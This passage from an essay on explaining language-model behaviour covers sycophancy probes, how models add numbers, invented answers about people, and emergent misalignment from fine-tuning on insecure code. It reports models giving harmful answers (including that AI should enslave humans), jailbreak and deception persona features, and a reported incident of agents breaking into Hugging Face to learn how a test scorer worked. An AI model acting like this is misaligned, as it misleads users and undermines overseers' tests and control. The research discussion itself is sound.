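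The narrower pattern may divide further, and the division may differ between models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) separated giving way on facts from giving way on opinions. In the prompts, the assistant first corrected a false claim or took a neutral position on an opinion, and the user then pushed back. The researchers trained a probe to recognise one kind of giving way and tested it on the other. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

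The probe trained on facts scored 0.98 on facts and 0.91 on opinions in Gemma-3-12B, but 0.91 and 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B. The two steering directions were also more alike in Gemma, where their cosine was 0.84, than in Llama, where it was −0.11. In Llama, the opinion direction moved sycophancy on opinions by 59 points, while the factual direction moved it by only 19. Baez and colleagues caution that the two sets of conversations may differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy. If the result holds, it is a reason to follow Kim and seek a separate lower link for each model.

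Distinct directions may not involve distinct mechanisms, though, because two directions might feed the same attention heads. To show that the mechanisms differ, researchers would have to find which parts of the network respond to each direction and affect the output.

### Several mechanisms at once

Mechanisms can also differ within one model. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, even in ordinary addition. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 Haiku uses at least two pathways. The words "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of sports in general, while the name raises the score of "basketball" and suppresses the alternatives. Deciding whether these are two mechanisms or two branches of one is another instance of Craver's problem.

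Othello-GPT, a small network trained to continue transcripts of the board game Othello with legal moves, seems to change mechanisms during a game. For most of the game it relies on an internal record of the board. When researchers alter that record, the network outputs moves that are legal only on the altered board. Towards the end it relies on the record less, perhaps because simple rules are enough once few empty squares remain. If so, "it outputs legal moves" would describe the whole game, but the explanation of an early move would not apply to a late one.

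Parallel mechanisms can also compete. Some models contain a circuit that follows the logical form of a syllogism, but other parts respond to whether its content is plausible. Such a model is less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. So some apples are institutions" than an argument of the same form with plausible content. Experiments on outputs alone could reveal that plausibility matters. Examining the model's internals also shows that the circuit for logical form is present when the model fails, but the other parts outweigh it.

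Beckmann and Queloz argue that even when a model performs well across many tasks, its behaviour can't show whether it relies on a few unifying principles or many shortcuts, which weakens our grounds for trusting it. This seems slightly too strong. In modular addition, researchers distinguished memorisation from rotation by testing the network on new sums, without inspecting its internals. But they knew which sums the network had already seen. It is far harder to know which inputs would expose a shortcut in a chat model trained on much of the internet.

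### Whether the lower link is needed

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that the search for mechanisms in AI is misguided. They think that large models, like other complex systems, are unlikely to have an explanation in terms of their parts that is both complete and short enough for people to understand. They recommend working from the top down, starting with a model's high-level characteristics. The essay *Interpretability through two lenses* makes a milder case for looking for "emergent simplicities" alongside circuits. Its example is thermodynamics, which describes a gas by a few variables such as pressure and temperature instead of tracking each molecule. It also mentions evidence that differently built networks converge on similar representations.

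Neither proposal asks researchers to study only outputs. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour studying internal representations spread across many neurons. A researcher can therefore accept their criticism of circuits and still want a lower link, as long as that link can consist of large-scale structure.

The gas example supports both sides. Boyle's law relates pressure to volume for gases with different molecules, and people used it for about two centuries before statistical mechanics explained it, so a pattern can be projectible without a known link to a lower level. But statistical mechanics also showed why the differences between molecules usually don't matter, and why they do matter when a gas is dense or close to condensing. Without that knowledge, people could learn the law's limits only by observing where it failed.

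A commenter on the essay objects that coarse variables may miss the failures that matter most for safety. If a one-sentence rhyme can get a model to ignore its restrictions, an average over millions of parameters will probably not reveal the weakness. The commenter adds that a variable is valuable only if someone can use it to steer the model predictably and with little effort. Behavioural patterns can also miss important failures, since a model that refuses 99.9% of harmful requests fits the pattern "it refuses" almost perfectly.

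David Kaplan and Craver set a stricter standard in 2011. They held that a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations in that mechanism. In one of their examples, people wag their two index fingers in alternation, and as they speed up, the fingers suddenly begin to move in step. An equation describes this switch accurately, but Kaplan and Craver deny that it explains the switch, because its variables describe the fingers' movements and not the nervous system that produces them.

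Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise, and "the model adopts the answer that the user states" doesn't meet it without further evidence. But the requirement concerns how a system produces a pattern. If we ask why the model said Sydney rather than Canberra, we can delete the user's remark and see the answer change, without matching anything to the network's parts. The upper link can therefore answer that question on its own. Training may also explain why the model acquired the tendency. Neither explains how the remark changed the answer, and without that explanation it is harder to predict how the model will respond to unfamiliar prompts.

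### A test on unfamiliar inputs

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether knowing a mechanism helps predict whether Llama-3-8B will answer correctly on inputs unlike those used to find the mechanism. In one task, the prompt gives a price range and an item's price, and the model says whether the price is in the range. The high-level account has two internal variables, which record whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one.

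Their best method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows.

1. On ordinary prompts, find the activations that correspond to a variable, using distributed alignment search.
2. Run the model on the new prompt and record those activations.
3. Insert them into several ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly, and run the rest of the network each time.
4. Check how often the outputs match what the high-level account predicts. The more often they match, the more likely the model's own answer to the new prompt is to be correct.

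Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's confidence (the probability it gave its own output) and with probes trained to recognise correct answers from the activations. They used five tasks and changed the prompts for each in two ways, for example by adding typing errors or translating them. The AUC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

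On ordinary price prompts, a probe at the last position scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. When the currency format changed, the probe fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856. Changing the language of the names in the indirect-object task lowered the model's accuracy from 98% to 83%. On those changed prompts, counterfactual simulation scored 0.997, and the best confidence-based score was 0.767. Overall, counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 comparisons and improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

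These results also bear on multiple realisation. If the model often reached correct answers to the changed prompts by some other mechanism, counterfactual simulation would wrongly predict errors on those prompts. The near-perfect score of counterfactual simulation on the indirect-object task suggests that this rarely happened there. The scores also reduce the worry that the search for matching activations creates the match, since the researchers fitted the match on ordinary prompts and it still made good predictions on changed ones.

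These results don't show that predictions from a network's internals beat every prediction from its behaviour. Confidence is a property of a single output, not a pattern across many. A stronger behavioural method would be to reword each prompt several times and check whether the model's answer stays the same, which also takes several runs. How researchers use the network's internals matters too. In the later experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, tools that only read activations did not help to predict the effects of editing a prompt, whereas Huang and colleagues inserted activations and observed the result.

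A mechanism is also less useful for prediction when researchers know only part of it. One of the five tasks was a multiple-choice exam on subjects from abstract algebra to international law. Huang and colleagues could specify only the mechanism for choosing among the lettered options. On ordinary exam questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 from the model's confidence. When they added distracting text, counterfactual simulation scored higher, at 0.810 to 0.770, but its advantage was far smaller than in the indirect-object task, for which they had an account of how the model reaches its answer.

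## Three attempted links in language models

Three lines of research on language models come close to a complete explanatory chain. They concern how a model adds two numbers, why it answers some questions about people and declines others, and why further training on a narrow task can lead it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Each identifies an output and a pattern that covers it, proposes a mechanism, and tests that mechanism with interventions.

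### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs 95 when given the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The pattern-level explanation is that the model adds two-digit numbers correctly. This upper link is strong, because the pattern implies that the model would have output 94 for 36 + 58, and anyone can check this by changing the prompt. Some open models show the pattern too. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three of them on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J (6 billion weights) got 80.5%, and Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%.

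For the lower link, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced Haiku's answer with an attribution graph and found two parallel routes. The first estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92. The second finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed into a feature for that combination, which feeds into one for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the estimate can be off by a few units without making the answer wrong.

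Anthropic's researchers then suppressed some of these features in the original model. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made it output 98, which is about the right size but ends in the digit that 9 + 9 would give. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model output 91. The two routes are therefore separable, though the account doesn't predict every result.

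The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in text that contains no sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. So "it answers sums correctly" is too narrow a description of what this mechanism produces, much as "it continues with the indirect object" was for GPT-2 small.

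When asked how it got 95, the model described the standard school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The attribution graph for this longer conversation showed the same features as the graph for the sum alone. The description is right about the last digit, but it includes a carry where the graph shows a rough estimate. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process. If so, the description is an output with its own pattern and mechanism, and we can't use it as evidence for the lower link.

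### Rules or rotations

Researchers have given two seemingly incompatible accounts of how open models do addition. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general procedure or a memorised list of answers. They used patching to find the parts of Llama3-8B that matter for the four basic operations. When they replaced everything else with its average activation, the model kept 96% of its performance, on a measure based on the logit of the correct answer. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough.

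Many of these neurons respond to a simple property of the problem. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. On 226 − 68, it slightly raises the logits of the right answer, 158, and nearby numbers. Other neurons follow different rules that also raise the logit of 158, and together they make it the highest.

An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the top neurons to at least one type of heuristic. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled every neuron of one type, accuracy on problems where that heuristic applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. The heuristics explain the model's errors less well. Problems the model got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons, on average, than problems it got right, although together those neurons contributed slightly less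 to the correct answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark instead describe an algorithm. They found that all three of their models encode a number as a point on a line together with a position on each of four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a generalised helix. On the circle with period 10, all numbers with the same last digit share a position. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model adds two numbers by adding their angles, as in the clock method for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the arithmetic would be as follows.

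| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What this implies about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | it is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | it is close to 95 |

With perfect precision, the last circle would be enough for any sum below 100. But neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle with period 10, neighbours are 36° apart.

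Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses this code by running the model on a sum with the wrong first number and patching in an activation for the right one. At the best layer, the original activation raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34. An artificial activation built from the helix raised it by 7.21, and one built from a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. The helix therefore captures most of the information about the first number that the model uses. It did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, where a general-purpose summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions had a larger effect.

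They also identified which of GPT-J's layers carry out each part of the computation. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, moves the two numbers to the last position. The feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later blocks convert it into an answer. When the researchers replaced the inputs to the most important neurons with values calculated from the helix, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two sets of angles into one. They suspect that it uses the trigonometric identity behind the clock method, but say the model may combine this method with others.

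These two accounts conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A neuron that reads the circle with period 10 and is active only near 180° follows the rule "active if the sum ends in 5", so it fits both accounts. Similarly, a neuron for sums in a certain range could read the circle with period 100. The two routes in Haiku also resemble a coarse circle and a fine one, although some of Haiku's features, such as those for numbers starting with 95, cannot be described simply in terms of circles. Nikankin and colleagues accept that circular features play a part and deny only that they are the whole mechanism.

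The accounts differ over whether the network represents the sum before it outputs an answer. Independent rules could push the output towards 95 without producing any activation that later layers could use as the sum. If the middle layers build a helix for the sum, the model could use it for something other than an immediate answer. One hint that models do this comes from Haiku's graph for "(4 + 5) * 3", where features for 4 + 5 push the output towards 9 but also feed into the steps that lead to 27.

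Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as what month is six months after August. The model seems to add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February, rather than move six places round the circle of twelve on which it encodes months. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find the activations that carry the result, then patched them from one kind of prompt into another. Patching from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model output February. Patching from the months question into a sum made it output 14, or sometimes 114. When activations from all the months questions were patched into sums, the model output the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never output a month.

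The addition happens in layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues found that the same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, handle months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The neurons fall into separate groups, each of which computes the sum for a circle with a different period. Both accounts were therefore partly right, because the network has an intermediate sum, as the clock account requires, and a few specialised neurons produce it, which is close to what the heuristics account describes.

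Llama-3.1-8B represents the twelve months on a circle in its activations but doesn't appear to use that circle to calculate. Finding that a network encodes numbers on circles is therefore weak evidence that it adds them by rotation, as in the clock algorithm.

Unlike a count of heuristics, the intermediate sum helps to explain individual errors. The model often fails on questions such as what month is twenty months after October. Feucht and colleagues patched activations from months questions that the model had answered wrongly into ordinary sums, and in 63% of cases it output the correct total for the months question (30 in this example). In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month. Saying that the model is bad at long intervals doesn't distinguish these errors from the rest.

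For addition, the weakest point is in the lower link. Researchers largely agree on which parts matter and what information those parts pass on, but not on how the layers turn two numbers into a sum. The method may also vary between models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained on addition from scratch, the tokeniser determines whether circular codes appear. When each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the resulting code depends randomly on the training algorithm.

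### Familiar names

When asked in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologised and gave no answer. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. It declined the same request about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

The proposed pattern is that the model declines questions about people with unfamiliar names, and may invent an answer when the name is familiar but the fact is not. This is a behavioural pattern only if familiarity can be measured without looking inside the network, for example by counting how often a name appears in public text or checking whether the model answers other questions about the person correctly.

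Lindsey and colleagues propose that the model declines to answer by default. Features that are active in any chat activate a group of "can't answer" features, which promote an apology. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, and features for familiar people and known answers suppress it. For Michael Jordan, the suppression succeeds and the model outputs "Basketball". For Karpathy, some of the same "known answer" features are active, though more weakly, and they suppress the apology even though the model can't name one of his papers.

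Several interventions support this. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes output a word such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. Suppressing them strongly enough on the Karpathy prompt made the model decline to answer. The Karpathy experiment concerns the invented answer itself, so it bears on the single-output condition in a way that an average over many names would not.

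Other results fit less well. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model decline. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

Javier Ferrando and colleagues had earlier used sparse autoencoders to find directions for known and unknown entities in Google's Gemma models. Steering with these directions could make a chat model decline questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones. Attempts to produce the first effect in Haiku failed, so the two models may differ, or the features found in Haiku may be incomplete. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before chat training, which suggests that chat training repurposed an existing signal.

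The mechanism explains why the model named a paper in the Karpathy reply rather than declining, but not why it named that particular paper. Lindsey and colleagues think the model made a plausible guess based on Karpathy's association with deep learning.

The upper link is the weakest part of this case. Examples from a few names show that familiarity can lead to an invented answer, but not how often it does or what share of invented answers it accounts for. A model might also invent a fact because it has confused two people or stored something false. To measure the pattern, researchers would need many names of varying fame, each with some questions that the model can answer and some that it can't.

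### Harmful answers after narrow training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models by training them further on replies containing computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting models gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including the claim that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

One pattern-level explanation of such an answer is that the model has taken on a persona. Its outputs on many subjects resemble what a malicious character would say in a story. This describes the outputs and doesn't imply that the network has a character. The explanation groups flawed code, cruel advice and threats, which have little else in common.

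A control experiment favours this explanation over one that mentions only the code. Training on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class did not produce broad misalignment. The code was still insecure, but providing it no longer fitted a malicious character.

Researchers have since looked for the persona inside the network. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used a sparse autoencoder to compare activations before and after fine-tuning, and found several "misaligned persona" features. One, labelled "toxic persona", controlled the behaviour most strongly. Anna Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different harmful data converged on similar directions, and that removing a direction found in one model reduced misalignment in others. Those models shared a base, so the convergence is less surprising than it would be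 in unrelated models. Anthropic researchers found directions, which they called persona vectors, for traits such as evil and sycophancy, and showed that changes in a trait after fine-tuning correlated with shifts along its direction.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues extended the comparison to four open-weight models. Fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions.) Steering with a single feature made ordinary models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Steering the other way brought misaligned models' rates of such answers almost back to their original levels.

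They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This supports the persona explanation because it links the features to characters in human-written text, not just to harmful outputs.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also argues that fine-tuning uses something the model already had. It claims interventional evidence for its account and criticises a similar one by Su and colleagues for relying on projections onto persona vectors, which show only an association. The paper also responds to Rao and colleagues, who argue that emergent misalignment and its repair are less robust than others had reported, and who found that the answers used in training differed in length. According to the paper, the difference was in safe answers that Rao and colleagues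 had generated for the repair, and matching the lengths removed an apparent immunity to misalignment but not the misalignment.

A rival to the persona explanation is that fine-tuning may damage the model's ability to keep different personas apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether this happens instead of, or as well as, a shift in the assistant towards a harmful persona. It proposes a test in which researchers fine-tune a model on harmful data while training it to preserve its original questionnaire answers for each of many personas. If the assistant still became harmful while the other personas stayed distinct, the shift could occur without that damage.

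The weakest part of this case is the persona, the pattern meant to connect the directions to the behaviour. The steering results are good evidence that certain directions control how often a model gives harmful answers, but to explain a persona, those directions must control something more specific than harmfulness. Sarcasm, deception and manipulation might be aspects of one character or separate tendencies that the same training strengthens. A persona should also predict traits not covered by the training data or the test for harm, such as a consistent tone or consistent claims about the speaker. Unless these predictions are tested, saying that a model has taken on a malicious persona may add little to saying that it now gives harmful answers.

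### What attribution graphs leave out

The accounts of addition and familiar names in Haiku rely on attribution graphs, which describe a replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues built theirs by replacing the neurons in Haiku's feed-forward blocks with 30 million features. Where the replacement's activations differ from Haiku's, they add "error nodes" to make up the difference, which nobody can interpret. The researchers also copy the attention weights from the original run without explaining them.

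Copying the attention weights could be a serious problem for an explanation of sycophancy. Anthropic's researchers traced Haiku's answer to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph attributed the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It didn't show how the model had selected that option, because the selection happened in the attention heads. The sycophancy prompts that Chen and colleagues used also require a letter as the answer, and attention heads carry the user's opinion to the end of the prompt. A graph of such a reply might therefore leave out most of the information needed for the lower link.

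The graphs also show only active features by default. The Karpathy reply depends partly on the "can't answer" features being suppressed, so a graph of that reply alone would not have shown their role. The researchers found it by comparing prompts with familiar and unfamiliar names.

Interventions on the original model can correct some of these faults, but not every successful intervention is informative. In this method, researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects on features before that layer are certain to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

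They report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. Their published cases come from these successes, so they show that a mechanism can operate but not how often it does. The model might handle the remaining prompts with similar mechanisms that are harder to read, or with different ones. Establishing a lower link requires knowing which, because the link concerns a tendency across many prompts.

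Another objection is that researchers label the features and group them by hand. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) argues that making a language model legible requires replacing it with simpler objects, such as features, circuits and graphs. The abstractions in these objects often come from the researcher, who may then mistake them for the model's own. Nikankin and colleagues concede something similar about their types of heuristic, which they defined by looking for patterns that humans can recognise.

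A label based on examples of a feature's activity can be wrong, as happened with addition. Anthropic's researchers at first looked at examples from ordinary text and took the feature for 6 + 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5. Recording its activity on all 10,000 two-digit sums reveals the error, because a feature for any sum ending in 5 would also respond to 7 + 8. Labels such as "known answer" and "toxic persona" can't be checked as completely, because nobody can list every question about a person or every malicious remark.

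But a researcher's categories don't guarantee the result of an experiment. The label "9 + 9" implied that the predicted year would end in 8, and it did. The same kind of reasoning implied 92 in the earlier experiment, but the model output 91. Because an experiment can contradict such a label, the label is more than a projection of the researcher's own ideas, and a more exact label is easier to contradict.

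Pafla and colleagues would still not call this explainability, which for them depends on what users can do with a system. They imagine a clinic that scores patients with chest pain. An abnormal heart trace adds 1 point, raised troponin (a sign of heart damage) adds 1, being over 65 adds 0.5, and a clear cause outside the heart subtracts 1. Patients with at least 2 points get a fast review. Someone over 65 with an abnormal trace scores 1.5, and a raised troponin result brings the score to 2.5, so the staff can say exactly what changed the decision. A chatbot given the same facts offers plausible reasons, but users can't tell from them what changing a single fact would do. By this standard, addition does well even without a mechanism, because changing a digit has a known effect on the correct answer. The familiar-name account can't yet be used to predict which names will lead Haiku to invent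 a paper.

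## Beliefs, desires and intentions as patterns

People usually explain one another's actions by citing beliefs and desires. If Ann takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry, her action is an instance of the general pattern that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. Hempel thought such explanations fitted his model once we added a premise about rationality. Ann was a rational agent, and any rational agent in her situation would take an umbrella, so she took one.

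Similar explanations of AI systems are now common. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR said the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scorer worked, not stealing the answers. This explanation implies that the agents would have behaved differently if they had already known how the scorer worked, but not that anyone has found a corresponding goal in their activations.

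We could explain the Sydney reply by saying that the model believes the capital is Canberra but wants to please the user, or that it wants to answer correctly and has come to believe the user. One reply can't distinguish these explanations, because we can make up for a change in the belief we attribute by changing the desire. Further replies might distinguish them. If the user adds that they would love to be corrected, a model that wants to please them should say Canberra, while one that now believes them should still say Sydney. Without such tests, someone could explain any output by choosing a suitable belief and desire afterwards, and the explanation would only redescribe the output.

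### The intentional stance

Dennett gave the best-known defence of treating beliefs as patterns in behaviour. He described three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its circuits. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its designers intended and work out the next move from the program. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational player and predict the move that makes sense given its beliefs and desires.

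1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it has had a chance to learn.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.

An opponent who knows nothing about a chess computer's program can still expect it to take an undefended queen. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail in this way has beliefs and desires. He later used the dot grids described above to argue that such patterns are real.

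He also imagined Martians who could predict the movement of every particle on Earth. They watch a woman take a phone call from her husband, who says he is bringing his boss home to dinner. She asks him to buy some wine. A human observer predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martians can calculate the same result, but without the intentional stance they would miss that the husband would still have brought the wine if he had taken a different road or car. We can therefore use the belief and the desire to infer something about what would have happened in other circumstances, which is what the upper link requires of a pattern.

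### Whether a good fit is enough

Interpretationists think that a good enough fit to behaviour is all there is to having a belief. Representationalists also require a suitable inner state. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe this state as one that carries information, has content we can evaluate, can cause things, and plays a certain role in how the system functions. For example, a belief that Canberra is Australia's capital might help produce both the answer to a geography question and advice on where to visit the Australian parliament.

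The two views disagree about a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. It stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up each reply as needed. Its conversation would fit the beliefs and desires of a sensible person, but it has no state about Canberra that contributes to many different replies. Anyone who considers only behaviour has to accept that the machine has beliefs, whereas a representationalist can deny this.

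Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, traces the same disagreement through the older project of radical interpretation. In 1973 Donald Davidson asked how we could work out what someone believes, wants and means from their behaviour alone. Lewis replied in 1974 with a version that gave the interpreter every physical fact about the person. For an AI system, Chalmers would start from the computational facts, including the weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and any relevant facts about the environment.

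The choice between these views affects the explanatory chain. To an interpretationist, "it believes that the capital is Canberra" states a pattern for the upper link, no matter how untidy the mechanism behind it is. To a representationalist, the same sentence already makes a claim about the lower link, and is false if the network has no suitable state.

### A network without separate beliefs

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in 1990 that some networks have no such states. They were writing about human psychology, at a time when many researchers hoped small neural networks would turn out to resemble the brain. They claimed that in everyday explanations, one belief can cause an action while another that would have justified it plays no part. For example, Alice might want to send e-mail and meet her research assistant, and believe she can do both at her office. It still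 makes sense to say that she went in today only because of the e-mail.

They trained a network with four hidden neurons to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false.

1. Everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate states that have content and cause behaviour.
2. The network stores all 16 propositions in the same weights, and many of those weights contribute to every answer.
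3. So it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition caused a particular answer.
4. If human memory works like this network, people have no beliefs of the kind that everyday psychology cites.

They then trained a second network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed throughout from those of the first, and the researchers could find nothing common to both networks that might be the belief that dogs have fur.

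Dennett replied that everyday psychology is a craft for predicting people and makes no such claim about separate inner causes, which in effect denies the first premise. Andy Clark argued that the separate states might appear at a higher level of description. Even when the weights overlap, a network's activations can fall into distinct clusters, and these can have different effects. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had anticipated an appeal to activations. They pointed out that a person goes on believing that dogs have fur while asleep, but an activation lasts only as long as the network is processing an input. Chalmers locates lasting beliefs in a network's weights and momentary judgements in its activations.

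Later experiments cast doubt on the second premise for large networks. Chalmers describes how Kevin Meng and colleagues located a middle layer of GPT-J that was especially important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Altering that layer can make the model say "Rome" instead and advise people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the altered model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", as a person who believed the tower was in Rome would. The stored fact is separate enough to edit, but it isn't yet much like a belief. Determining whether a network has separate belief states therefore seems to require experiments on that network rather than a general argument about distributed storage.

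### Logging a system's thoughts

Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for explaining an AI system by its attitudes to propositions. These attitudes include belief, desire and degrees of confidence, and "it is hot outside" is an example of a proposition. He argues that finding concepts in a network is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Finding the proposition is not enough either, because a system that represents an earthquake as having happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal.

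He challenges researchers to build a thought logger, a program that lists a system's most important attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a confidence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. To avoid arguments about whether machines have minds, he allows attitudes in a generalised sense, in which even a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of 70. He accepts that an account of the algorithm will often predict a system's outputs better than the log, but thinks the account would miss reasons and generalisations that the log would show.

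Chalmers sees several obstacles. Nobody has a complete theory of what gives an inner state its content. Most theories rely on information (what the state correlates with), use (what the state causes), or both. Probing relies mostly on information, so researchers need labelled examples. They can label statements about a board game as true or false, but they have no comparable list of a model's goals. The editing experiments rely on use, and each deals with a single fact chosen in advance.

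Sparse autoencoders don't need such a list, but they are better at finding concepts than propositions. One that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has a "sycophancy" feature, which is active when the model's output is sycophantic. Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. The feature may therefore mark a disposition, so we can't infer from it that the model has the goal of being sycophantic.

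Jiahai Feng and colleagues have made some progress towards recovering whole propositions. They combined a probe for names, a probe for countries and a probe that detects which name goes with which country, and recovered propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". A model's written reasoning also comes in whole sentences, but it often misdescribes or omits what led to the answer.

Another difficulty comes from Putnam, who argued that the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. On a planet whose seas contained a different liquid that looked and behaved like water, people with the same inner states as ours would be thinking about that liquid rather than water. If he was right, activations alone don't determine what a system believes. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter the relevant facts about the environment, or settling for descriptions such as "the clear liquid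 around here".

### Probing for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions that an inner state must meet to count as a belief. They acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't require inner representations, so representationalists can use the conditions as a test, but interpretationists need not accept them.

1. Accuracy: the state is generally right about matters on which we would expect the system to be right.
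2. Coherence: such states fit together. If the system represents a statement as true, for example, it represents the negation as false.
3. Uniformity: the system represents truth in the same way across different subjects.
4. Use: the state helps to produce the system's outputs.

No single condition is enough. Some probes look for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1, but a direction for "most people believe this" or for what a character in a story believes could also do that. Accuracy isn't enough either, because a probe can learn some other property that correlates with truth in the examples. Coherence and uniformity are also matters of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to be partly uniform.

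In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann found that a probe of this kind, trained on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones. A person who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia can also tell that "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" is false, so the probe had detected something too narrow to be a representation of truth.

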